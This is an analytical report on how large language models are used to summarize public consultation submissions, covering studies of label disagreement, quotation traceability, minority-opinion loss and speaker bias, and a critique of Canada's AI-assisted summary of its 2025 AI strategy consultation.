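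The evidence for this is thin. The annotator had seen the models' second-round labels, so some of the nine ideas may have come from them. The instructions also limited the models to one or two words, while the annotator could write a phrase. "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people" is more informative than "healthy food access" partly because it is longer. There was only one annotator, and the results depend on how the researchers merged the labels. Llama's second-round label counted as new for half of the comments when software grouped the labels, but for only 30% after the researchers merged them by hand.

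One of the 40 comments shows the need for human reading more clearly than the totals do. A trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote about families who use SNAP benefits at small local shops because they have little transport. Gemini labelled the letter "Improves participant nutrition", while the annotator labelled it "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". Najera and colleagues treat this as a difference between a narrower and a broader theme, but taken literally, one label describes a benefit of the rule and the other a harm. Someone needs to reread that letter, and comparing the labels is an easy way to find it.

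How much work the method saves depends on which disagreements an agency has people review. With the expert list, the models disagreed in some way on 883 comments, or 70% of the docket. If people read only those with three or more arguments or a dispute over support, the number falls to 266. In the open experiment, reviewing every disagreement would mean reading nearly all the comments.

The method also can't find mistakes that all the models share, and they seem to share many. The models were each wrong about support or opposition on 4% to 7% of the test comments. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on roughly 22% of comments, but they disagreed on 6.3%. Some mistakes may have appeared with only some wordings, and so not in each model's most frequent answer. More likely, several models misread the same comments, or the human labels for those comments were wrong.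 Either way, an agency would need to check some of the comments on which the models agree.

### Whoever merges the themes

The expert list raised agreement from 1.4% to 29.9%, partly by limiting what the models could report. Haynes-Maslow and colleagues had found three main themes in the comments: arguments for the rule, arguments against it, and ways to help shops comply. The models' list has seven categories of support and ten of opposition, but none for helping shops comply. A shopkeeper's request for a grant to buy a refrigerator would have had to go under "Equipment and Supplies", which counts as opposition, or be left without a category.

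In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) studied the same choice from the perspective of the people who set up the software. They analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. Five experts read the documents by hand. A statistical topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics and no quotations. A customized version of GPT-4, supervised by the researchers, produced 713 codes (short labels for passages), from which the researchers built 12 themes. Finally, a script sent each document to a GPT model and returned 473 codes.

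The supervised version grew out of a pilot by Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), reported in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*. They wrote down the model's role and the steps it had to follow, and required a direct quotation for every code. The model did the initial labelling, and the researchers developed the themes themselves.

The script, which was meant to be the automatic option, handled every document separately. It therefore returned 57 overlapping themes, and the researchers had to write criteria for merging them into nine. Turobov and Coyle argue that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist", and they call this authorship. The script still needed human judgement in the set-up and at the end, where a reader of the finished analysis is less likely to notice it.

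All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. They differed in speed, cost, depth and control, and Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between them. The experts noticed unstated assumptions that the models missed, but the models could cover far more text. The right balance between depth and speed depends on the purpose of the analysis and who has to answer for it, so Turobov and Coyle want a named official in each department to approve the method.

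This is right in general, but a particular purpose can rule out some methods. An agency that must answer significant comments can't do so from 14 rough topics without quotations, however cheap they are to produce. The study is also weak evidence of how well the methods would handle consultations, because UN documents are formal and carefully edited, unlike most submissions. Since the researchers used the experts' reading as the standard for depth, the comparison also wasn't designed to show what the experts had missed.

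Turobov and Coyle recommend the supervised method as the default. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already tried something close to it on a proposed rule for Head Start, a federal programme for young children. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an LLM tagged segments of the comments by topic, sentiment and intent (for example, asking a question or making a suggestion). It also drafted a summary for each topic. Policy experts chose most of the topics, and specialists from the Office of Head Start then reviewed the comments topic by topic and refined the drafts.

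Tagging segments by intent would have classed that shopkeeper's request for a refrigerator as a suggestion, whichever side the shopkeeper was on. But the specialists read the comments as the model had sorted them, so a segment under the wrong topic could reach the wrong specialist. HHS lists the pilot as retired in February 2024. Its entry describes the benefit as better baseline information and faster work on the final rule, which is plausible but impossible to judge because the entry gives no accuracy figures.

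### A quotation for every label

If people will always disagree about the best set of themes, an agency can at least let others check the one it used. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system for this at Utrecht and Maastricht universities. They applied it to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. The Act is meant to address problems such as addictive design, exploitative subscriptions and dark patterns (interfaces that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make).

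The call drew 4,325 submissions between July and October 2025, of which 4,322 were usable. Most were short replies typed into a web form, but some came with long PDF attachments. The system works in six steps:

1. Software converts the PDFs to text and cuts them into paragraphs. Each web-form reply stays in one piece.
2. Software scores the PDF paragraphs to separate real prose from debris such as broken tables. It normally skips those with low scores but keeps a record of them.
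3. A small model, GPT-5 nano, reads one passage at a time and assigns it to any of seven prepared topics that the passage clearly supports. It may create a new topic if none of the seven fits.
4. For every topic, the model must copy at least one quotation from the passage, word for word and as short as possible.
5. Software and researchers merge new topics that mean the same thing.
6. A public dashboard shows each topic with its quotations, the paragraphs they came from and the submissions behind them.

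The system produced 15,368 topic labels supported by 20,951 quotations. Bertaglia and colleagues searched for each quotation in its source paragraph, allowing for small differences, and found 99.1% of them. The model may have altered or invented the other 190 or so.

This is a large improvement on a summary that says only that "many respondents were concerned about age checks", because a sceptical official, journalist or respondent can open the topic and read what people wrote. It is also better than trusting a model to supply quotations. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, 27% of the extracts that one version of GPT-4o supplied were summaries rather than people's actual words, which a simple text search would have caught.

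Allowing new topics also helped. About 11% of the labels, including age verification, digital ownership and censorship by payment companies, fell outside the seven prepared topics. A fixed list would have left these out, as the American list left out the ideas for helping shops.

The drawback was that the model created many near-synonyms, such as "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". It created 1,458 new topics for roughly 1,750 labels, so it used most of them only once. The researchers reduced the 1,458 topics to 224, partly by folding new topics into the seven prepared ones when the wording was similar. Turobov and Coyle call this sort of merging authorship, but here the dashboard offers both the original and the merged topics, so anyone can see what the researchers combined.

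### What a quotation cannot show

A quotation proves that somebody wrote certain words. If a summary reports a concern about digital ownership that no submission mentions, the model has no real passage to quote, and a text search for its quotation finds no match. The search takes seconds because each claim cites one passage in one document.

Checking a model's quotations against a submission doesn't reveal arguments the model left out. Suppose a charity's submission makes four arguments and the model finds three of them, each with an exact quotation. The match rate is 100%, but the fourth argument appears nowhere in the results, and somebody has to read the submission to find it. Quotations therefore help to check precision but not recall, the two measures that the F1 score combines.

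The mental health study gives an idea of how much models can miss. GPT-4o without extra reference material found 56% of the passages that the human researchers had picked out, and a version with such material found only 29%. The researchers' choices aren't the only reasonable ones. Even if the models had accurately quoted every passage they found, they would still have missed the others.

Omissions can enter the European system at several points. Bertaglia and colleagues think the worst errors happen when PDFs are converted and cut up, because a model can't recover an argument from two columns of text that the software has run together. The American docket had the same problem, since 13 attachments were scanned images that each yielded about 15 characters of garbage.

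The scoring of paragraphs adds another risk. It rewards length and a high proportion of letters, and penalizes digits:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a paragraph normally needs a combined score of 0.5 to reach the model. A brief recommendation with values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.48 and be excluded, unless a rule that guarantees each document some minimum coverage applied. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula works poorly on tables, itemized recommendations and short statements. Organizations often use these parts of a position paper to say what they want.

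The model also returned no topic for 33.6% of the passages it received. Many of these were presumably signatures, headings and other text it was instructed to ignore. Some may have been arguments it missed, and readers can't use the quotations to tell the two apart.

Even a genuine quotation can support the wrong label. A respondent may write "age checks protect children" only to reject the idea in the next sentence, and a model told to copy the shortest possible passage is more likely to leave out the rejection. In the American study, the models and the annotator all supplied quotations for the 40 comments but still disagreed about the main argument. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) recommends that researchers check labels against the original text and report the percentage they could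 confirm. At 20 seconds per label, checking all 15,368 would take about 85 hours, which is feasible for a major piece of legislation.

To check for omissions, a reader has to start from the submissions rather than the labels. The European system makes this easier than most because it records what it skipped. The dashboard shows 137 submissions with no topic, few enough for one person to read in full. A reader could take a random sample of the skipped and empty passages. If 300 sampled passages contained no missed arguments, the true rate would probably be below 1%. That would be reassuring about the general picture, but 10,000 such passages could still contain up to 100 missed arguments, and a sample can't show that none of them was important.

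People can read everything, as they did in Scotland. In an entry for another comment tool, HHS says that staff manually review all comments after the software has grouped them, and that the law requires this. The model then saves time by grouping similar comments, but staff still have to read them all.

The dashboard also offers an easier check that Consult doesn't. Anyone can open a submission and see its full text next to the topics and quotations the model took from it. A respondent whose main argument is missing can find out without waiting for an official to sample that submission, and the person who wrote a submission is usually the quickest to notice what a summary has left out. This only works where submissions are public, and it favours organizations with staff who have time to look.

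## An experiment on minority opinions in AI summaries

Quotations can't show whose opinions a summary leaves out, so researchers have to check how much of each person's opinion reached the summary. Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with thousands of Americans and 18 LLMs in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They found that the summaries reflected minority opinions less well than other opinions. The difference was fairly small but appeared with nearly every model. How much it matters depends on who did the scoring and on how well one thinks a fair summary should represent minority opinions.

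### Scoring a summary against one opinion

The researchers chose ten questions on current topics. Five asked people to take a side, for instance on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?" A different group of 300 people answered each question, which gave 3,000 written opinions.

Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. For each summary, the researchers recruited six new people, who first wrote their own opinion on the question. These participants then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The 3,000 opinions and 4,500 sets of ratings make up the DeliberationBank dataset.

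The main test needed hundreds of thousands of ratings, too many to collect from people, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human sets. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts how that person would rate the summary. To score a summary of 300 opinions, the researchers ran the judge once for each opinion and averaged the results.

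The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, but the conversion leaves room at both ends for the comparisons between summaries:

score = (rating + 1) ÷ 8

A rating of 1 therefore becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Averaged over all four qualities, the best model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.622, which is about a 4 ("slightly good"). The worst, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.550, or about 3.4.

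Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to make use of larger batches. The first 100 people may instead have already made most of the common points, so that the next 200 added little. Either way, the plateau doesn't justify summarizing only a sample of submissions. A random sample of 100 from 1,000 submissions has a 73% chance of missing an argument that only three people made.

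### Two kinds of minority

For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on the tariff question and another 1,000 on the question about AI in people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways.

For the first, respondents said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who answered no or weren't sure counted as everyone else.

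The second looked for unusual text. Software turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar opinions lay close together. It then measured how crowded the space around each opinion was, compared with the space around its 20 nearest neighbours, and selected the opinions in unusually empty spots. For tariffs, it did this separately for supporters, opponents and the undecided, and selected the most isolated tenth of each group. An unusual opinion in this sense is one that gives uncommon reasons for a common position.

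| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose text was statistically unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| People picked at random | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The random groups rule out the possibility that any small group would score lower. The researchers also applied the second definition to all ten original questions, and the average gap was again about 0.036.

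Fewer than one in ten of the people who met either definition met both. On tariffs, the published figures imply an overlap of about 18 people in 1,000, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Knowing that someone felt outnumbered therefore tells us very little about whether anyone else wrote the same thing. For example, one person who felt in the minority wanted more data before judging the tariffs, which many others had also said. Another person, who didn't feel in the minority, thought tariffs were useful because they restarted conversations about race.

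For a consultation, the second definition is closer to what officials need, since it concerns what people wrote. But it doesn't distinguish a valuable objection from a digression. One unusual answer about AI came from somebody who used it to help ferment kombucha, and a summary for policymakers could leave that out without harming anyone.

### How much the gaps prove

The people who rated the summaries hadn't written any of the opinions being summarized. This is acceptable for training a judge, which only has to learn when a summary reflects an opinion. The judge produced all the scores behind the minority gaps, so the finding depends on the judge's accuracy.

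The judge's scores for representativeness had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings it hadn't seen (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, 0 none). General-purpose LLMs did worse, including GPT-5, which reached 0.37 when given five worked examples. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the judge's correlation fell to 0.20. Some of the shortfall from perfect agreement must come from differences between raters, because each rating came from only one person, but the study doesn't measure how much.

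Random errors in the judge would mostly cancel out over 1,000 opinions, but consistent errors would not. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions whatever the summary contains, that alone will produce a minority gap. This is a real possibility because the judge does worse on unfamiliar material, and statistically unusual opinions are unfamiliar by definition. The researchers could test for it by asking a few hundred people from each minority to rate summaries of their own opinions.

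Across the ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5. If the gap came from a lack of skill, the better models should have had a clearly smaller one. This makes it more plausible that the gap comes from the judge, or from the task itself, since any short summary will resemble typical opinions more than unusual ones.

The study has no human baseline, and civil servants who had to fit 1,000 opinions into two pages might do no better. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) offers a rare comparison with human writing. For 12 Swiss proposals that went to a popular vote, short AI-written statements generally covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press release did. However, LLMs simulated the lawmakers whose views the statements were meant to cover, and parties write press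 releases to look united. Human review doesn't guarantee that minority opinions are included either. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) found that the official summaries of Canada's AI consultation most often left out dissenters, even though staff had reviewed the AI's work.

The researchers asked the models for an overall summary and did not mention minority views or distinct arguments. The experiment therefore measures what the models do by default, and a department could explicitly ask them to include both.

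Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models, and research on related tasks has produced mixed results. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had models summarize film reviews in which critics often contradicted each other. GPT-5 handled the disagreement reasonably well, while weaker models tended to downplay it. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 LLMs on political news and found that medium-sized models were often fairer than larger ones. Newer models may well leave out fewer minority views, but a department would have to test the model it uses to know.

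### Who the commenter is

DeliberationBank's two definitions of a minority don't concern social groups. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a writer's social group directly in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*. They took 182 comments on two American environmental proposals, removed anything that identified the writer, and added a new name and occupation. They then had eight LLMs summarize each comment many times, changing only the name and occupation.

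Gender made no difference. Race had no consistent effect, and the small effects depended on the name used. Occupation did matter, as all eight models produced summaries that were less similar to the original when the writer was a "street vendor" than when the same words came from a "financial analyst". The average difference was about 1%, and the language in the street vendor's summaries was simpler by 0.7 of a school grade.

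Part of that 1% may come from the way Kim and colleagues measured similarity. If a summary repeats the writer's occupation, the words "street vendor" alone may make it less similar to a text about environmental regulation than "financial analyst" would. But that can't explain the worst cases. One model summarized a comment in detail when it had no name attached, but wrote that there was no further substantive feedback when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor. An official who read only that summary would have had no reason to open the comment. A department can easily prevent this by removing names and occupations before the model processes the text, except where the occupation is part of the argument.

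Spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference, as in the Incubator for AI's earlier test on artificial answers. Dialect is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is old. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) found that summaries of tweets often contained a smaller share of posts in African American English than the original collections did, but the algorithms it tested predate today's LLMs. Joshi et al. (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, describe past work on dialect in summarization as limited. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested three small LLMs on summarizing interviews about people's lives. One model's summaries were less faithful for Black men than for everyone else, but the other two had different gaps, so the results don't show which groups LLMs generally summarize less faithfully.

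### Speakers lost in the middle of a debate

Omissions are easier to trace in summaries of parliamentary debates, because the record names everyone who spoke. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five LLMs summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, a period with official English translations.

Ordinary measures of similarity work badly here. The researchers showed this with an invented debate in which one speaker wants to spend more on doughnuts, another calls this a waste of money and a third prefers pastries. A common measure gave a score of 0.72 to a summary that swapped the first two speakers' opinions, but only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase.

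The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. A second model read only the summary and wrote down what each speaker had apparently said, and software compared each reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary had ignored someone, the model had nothing to write down for that person. Human experts judged 96% of a sample of these reconstructions accurate. In the doughnut debate, the new method cut the swapped summary's score to 0.50, but the correct paraphrase still scored only 0.56. The method is good at detecting speakers who have been left out, but less reliable for fine differences.

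The summaries left out many speakers. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, entirely ignored many who spoke in the middle of the debate. Two Claude models favoured those who spoke early, and GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order. Speakers of less widely used languages were also represented less well. Most models also represented parties that were not left of centre less well, mainly because the summaries included less of what they had said.

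Cunningham and colleagues then tried three fixes:

1. They told the model to give equal attention to all speakers. This had no significant effect on the bias in speaking order.
2. They had the model summarize each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations) and then combine the results. This helped some models.
3. They added a step in between, in which the model combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the final summary. This reduced the bias in speaking order for all five models, partly at the expense of those who had spoken first.

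None of the fixes reliably closed the gaps between languages or parties. The language gap may be partly an artefact, because it also appeared when the models worked from the official English translations. Some meaning may have been lost in translation, or the software may compare texts less accurately across languages. The party gap is harder to explain as an artefact. In Phi-4 it became visible only after the third fix, because the model had previously left out too many speakers to reveal it.

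In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues list the order of opinions as a source of bias, but their appendix reports no consistent effect in the two models they checked. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the introduction's claim. The two studies may be compatible. In 1,000 opinions about tariffs, the common points recur throughout, so a model can neglect the middle of the text and still pick them up from either end. A point that only one person makes, on page 400, could be missed, and an average over all opinions would hide its loss.

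In the third fix, as in Consult, the model extracts the content of each submission before anything is combined. Aghaebe and colleagues go further by using a formula, rather than the model, to do the combining. An LLM records each critic's verdict on aspects of the film such as plot and acting, the formula merges the verdicts, and an LLM puts the result into words. This made weaker models perform about as well as stronger ones. A merged verdict of "mixed" may be enough for a film, but a minister needs to know who disagrees and why.

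Developers can also change the model itself. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained models to prefer fairer summaries. The models' summaries became fairer without getting worse in other respects. But developers first have to decide what counts as fair.

### What a fair summary owes a minority

Suppose a rail company proposes to replace its ticket offices with a phone app and receives 1,000 submissions, 30 of them from disabled passengers. Twenty of the 30 say that the app doesn't work with screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people. Six say they need staff to help them board. The other four welcome the app because they find queuing painful. The submissions contain 20 distinct arguments in total, and only the disabled passengers make these three. An LLM has to summarize all the submissions in 500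 words.

| Standard | Space for the 30 | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers | 15 words | Some disabled passengers object |
| Equal space for each group | 250 words | Everything the 30 said, but much less from the other 970 |
| One mention per argument | 75 words | All three arguments, including the one in favour |
| Extra weight for those most affected | Whatever somebody decides | The same arguments, in more detail |

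Researchers have mostly debated the first two. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) defines proportional representation as giving each group the same share of the summary as it has of the original text, but doesn't recommend it over other standards. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) favors it because a summary is supposed to compress a text without changing its balance. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) links equal space to the idea that society should correct inequalities people did nothing to deserve.

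The choice of fairness standard can change which model looks fair. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) compared proportional representation with a standard under which a summary should cover each group's documents equally well, and got very different results for the same models. A department therefore has little use for a "fair" rating unless it knows which standard the evaluation used.

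The case for proportionality is strong when the reader wants to know how common a view is. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of guests are happy and 40% complain about noise. A summary based on a few reviews chosen for relevance may mention only the happy guests, even though every sentence in it traces back to a real review. A consultation summary that gave one sentence to an objection from 400 people and one to an objection from four, without including the numbers, would mislead in a similar way.

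But fifteen words are too few to explain the screen-reader problem, which is perhaps the most useful point in the 1,000 submissions because the company could fix it. More refined versions of proportionality don't solve this either. One rule from voting theory, justified representation, guarantees that a sufficiently large group with a shared opinion won't go entirely unrepresented. If officials choose seven opinions to represent 1,000 people, a group needs about 143 members to qualify. The 20 people with screen readers would qualify only if officials chose at least 50 opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the rule, in which case officials could fill the other five places with any opinions they liked.

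Mentioning every distinct argument once fits the purpose of a consultation better, since officials are supposed to weigh reasons rather than count supporters. It is also closer to the American duty to answer significant comments, and it would have included the point about the legal defect that about 20 replies raised in Haringey. *ThreadSumm* (2026) uses a similar measure for online discussions, the share of opinion clusters that a summary mentions. But it is hard to decide which arguments are distinct. If the software groups the screen-reader problem with complaints from people who dislike smartphones under a heading such as "digital access", the summary will mention the heading and omit the screen-reader problem. If it treats 200 slightly different arguments as distinct, a 500-word summary would have two and a half words for each.

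The case for giving disabled passengers extra weight is that the proposal inconveniences most passengers but may stop a blind passenger from buying a ticket at all. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) points out that the stakes of American environmental rules are also unevenly spread across the population, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that good decisions depend on representing the people they affect, directly or indirectly. Neither paper specifies how much more space such people should get. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* lets users set any target, so a department could give disabled passengers 30% of the summary, but nothing in the submissions gives the department a way to judge whether 30% is right. Ticket clerks who would lose their jobs could also claim to be the most affected.

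I would be wary of settling that question inside a summarizing tool, where nobody outside can see it.

A department can ask for a summary that lists every distinct argument, how many people made it and which groups they came from. Officials then decide how much the blind passengers' objection should count, and explain the decision to people who can challenge it.

By this standard, the scores in DeliberationBank measure the wrong thing. A blind passenger could give a low rating to a summary that clearly mentioned the screen-reader problem once, because the rest was about queues. The overall average, like Consult's average F1 score, can also stay high while a small group fares badly. To find out whether the screen-reader problem is in the summary, somebody has to list the arguments in the submissions and check the summary for each one.

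## Canada's consultation on its AI strategy: a summary without numbers

In February 2026 the Canadian government published an AI-assisted summary of a large consultation, along with the submissions. This let outsiders check the summary for missing arguments, and several tried. But they couldn't compare their results with official figures, because the government never reported how many people held any of the opinions it described.

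### Thirty days, 26 questions

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, took submissions on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities, think tanks and charities to write reports on their own fields.

According to the official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organizations took part, the most in the ministry's history. They gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, or fewer than six each on average. Because participants chose which questions to answer, "respondents" means a different group in each chapter of the summary. The ministry also received 32 reports from the task force and close to 300 other letters and papers that didn't follow the questionnaire.

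ISED did publish numbers about who replied, but these also need careful reading. ISED's web page on the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists the share from information technology as 35%. Only 1,860 participants named a sector, so that 35% is 645 people, under 6% of all participants.

The consultation asked how Canada could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions" and about barriers to adopting AI. It didn't ask whether Canada should speed up adoption at all, so anyone who thought it shouldn't had to say so when answering a different question.

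The wording of the questions also affects what the summary can show. One question asked what it would take to "attract, develop and retain top AI talent", and the summary's first finding is that respondents strongly emphasized the need to attract, retain and develop top AI talent. Many probably did care about this, but answers to that question would mostly have been about talent anyway.

### The pipeline as ISED described it

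ISED ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. ISED also built its own "classification pipeline" from four LLMs: Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, and three American models, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. People reviewed the results at several stages, and ISED required a success rate of at least 90% in assigning answers to specific categories. The summary uses the pipeline's text, partly in paraphrase and partly word for word. ISED processed the expert reports the same way.

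Canada disclosed more than many governments do, but it left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the work. Much of the list below comes from Attard-Frost's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted several of the same gaps.

| Part of the work | What ISED disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
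| Models | The names of all four | What each one did, and what happened when they disagreed |
| Sorting | That the models used themes and subthemes | The prompts and the criteria for each theme |
| Human review | That it took place at several stages | How many answers people checked, and how |
| Accuracy | A success rate of at least 90% | How ISED defined and measured success |
| Results | The main themes | How many answers fell under each, and any weighting |
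| Writing | That some text came straight from the models | Which text |
| Privacy | That the pipeline was "internal" | Whether personal data left Canada or helped to train a model |

ISED's 90% success rate for sorting answers is hard to interpret. In the British tests of Consult, the tool and a reviewer chose identical themes for at most 73% of answers, so 90% agreement with careful readers would be far better. ISED more likely used an easier test, such as asking a reviewer whether a label looked reasonable, or counting the answers that received a specific label. Even if the figure is accurate, some 6,400 answers could have been sorted wrongly. It also covers only the sorting, not whether the sentences written about each theme were fair.

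ISED also consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the expert reports to "help refine the search for meaningful minority opinions". ISED didn't explain how this worked. If a rare opinion counted as meaningful when an expert had also raised it, the method would have favoured opinions the task force shared. Critics had already complained that the task force leaned towards industry.

In ISED's declaration of its AI use, the paragraph admitting that the authors took text from the pipeline appears twice in a row with almost identical wording, a small sign that the last human check was hurried.

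### Counting words

BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its staff took four themes from the summary, listed related words for each and counted them with a short program. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, and language about harms in 34.6%. Ethical harms came up in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

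A word count covers every answer, and anyone with the same word lists can repeat it. But it doesn't show whether a person agrees or disagrees with an idea. For example, "I don't believe AI will bring economic growth" counts towards economic benefits. BetaKit treated words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as possible signs of concern about harm, so its count of concerned answers could include a company promoting its ethical AI.

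The questionnaire's wording makes this worse. One question asked how to keep research "ethically grounded", and another asked about the "business enabling environment". "Ethics" and "environment" were both among the ten most common word families, but some of those mentions may just repeat the questions, and some uses of "environment" may refer to business conditions rather than environmental harm. How much this matters depends on the full word lists, but BetaKit's article gives only examples.

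BetaKit also didn't say what counts as an entry. If each answer is an entry, a lobby group that answered all 26 questions could count 26 times as much as a nurse who answered one. If the 34.6% combines ethical and environmental harms, the percentages imply that about nine in ten entries that mentioned environmental harms also mentioned ethical ones, which is possible but surprising.

BetaKit made one clear mistake when it relied partly on AI adoption's place as ISED's second theme to suggest that productivity mattered less to respondents than the summary implied. ISED listed its subjects in the order of the questionnaire, so their order doesn't show how much each mattered to respondents.

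The count suggests that harms were a major subject in a consultation that mostly asked about growth. The one-point gap is too small to matter. Before the count appeared, Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy* had mocked ISED's remark that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, because it implied that the two had similar weight. BetaKit's figures suggest that the two subjects came up about equally often, but they don't show how many people were on each side.

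It would take little work to estimate what share of respondents wanted faster adoption, slower adoption or neither. Two people could read the answers of 400 randomly chosen respondents, about 2,300 answers in all, and classify each respondent. The percentages would be accurate to within about five points for everyone who replied, though not for Canadians in general.

### A second AI reads the expert reports

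Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, checked the other half of the summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he describes uploading all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He then compared the results with ISED's version.

In Geist's reading, the experts thought Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into products, and that delay was already doing damage. Some thought grants protected weak companies and that the government should buy from good ones instead. The experts also disagreed about regulation. Geist argued that ISED had turned these views into a set of balanced priorities and created "an illusion of consensus that isn't really there".

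A weakness of this method is that Geist asked the models for disagreements, and ISED may not have. Asking for disagreements will produce a summary with more conflict than asking for common themes, even if nobody has softened the findings.

Michael Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), which ChatGPT generated, also plays down disagreement. It reports "a striking level of consensus" on what is wrong and describes the dispute over regulation as one of "sequencing", meaning whether rules should come before or after wide use of AI.

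The reports themselves are blunter. A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. Daniel Debow, who chairs the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted light rules and told the government not to revive its lapsed AI bill. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted "red lines" and an independent regulator. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed extending an online harms law to AI platforms. The three disagree about how much regulation Canada should have, and a better sequence wouldn't settle that.

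BetaKit's reporter found that the experts largely agreed on the problems but proposed widely varying and sometimes conflicting solutions. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who had looked through some of the reports, came to the same conclusion. Their findings therefore support Geist's main claim without relying on AI.

Some of the details are less well supported. Geist wrote that ISED's summary didn't engage with the experts' case for government purchasing over grants. ISED did report that experts wanted the government to be an early customer for AI companies, and it mentioned "risk-averse purchasing", but it left out the criticism of grants. One expert, Sonia Sennik, called for "procurement over grants", and another, James Neufeld, complained that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies. ISED listed grants among the kinds of investment that experts favoured.

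BetaKit published its reading in the same week as the official summary, so one person could read the 32 reports in a few days. ISED had a good reason to use AI on 64,600 answers, but much less reason to rely on it for 348 pages from advisers the minister had chosen. An official could have read all those pages and recorded who disagreed with whom.

### Models, officials or the genre

The softening has at least three possible causes. The models may have produced bland text, officials may have removed disagreements that were awkward for the government, or reports of this kind may always read this way. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was".

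ChatGPT's treatment of the regulation dispute is some evidence against the models, since no official edited it. Weaker models also tended to downplay disagreement in the experiment with film reviews, and three of ISED's four models were their makers' small, cheap versions.

But the chapters on the public's answers aren't especially bland. They report that "skepticism runs deep", that many people warned of an AI bubble, and that many wanted strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported "deep skepticism" as the main finding.

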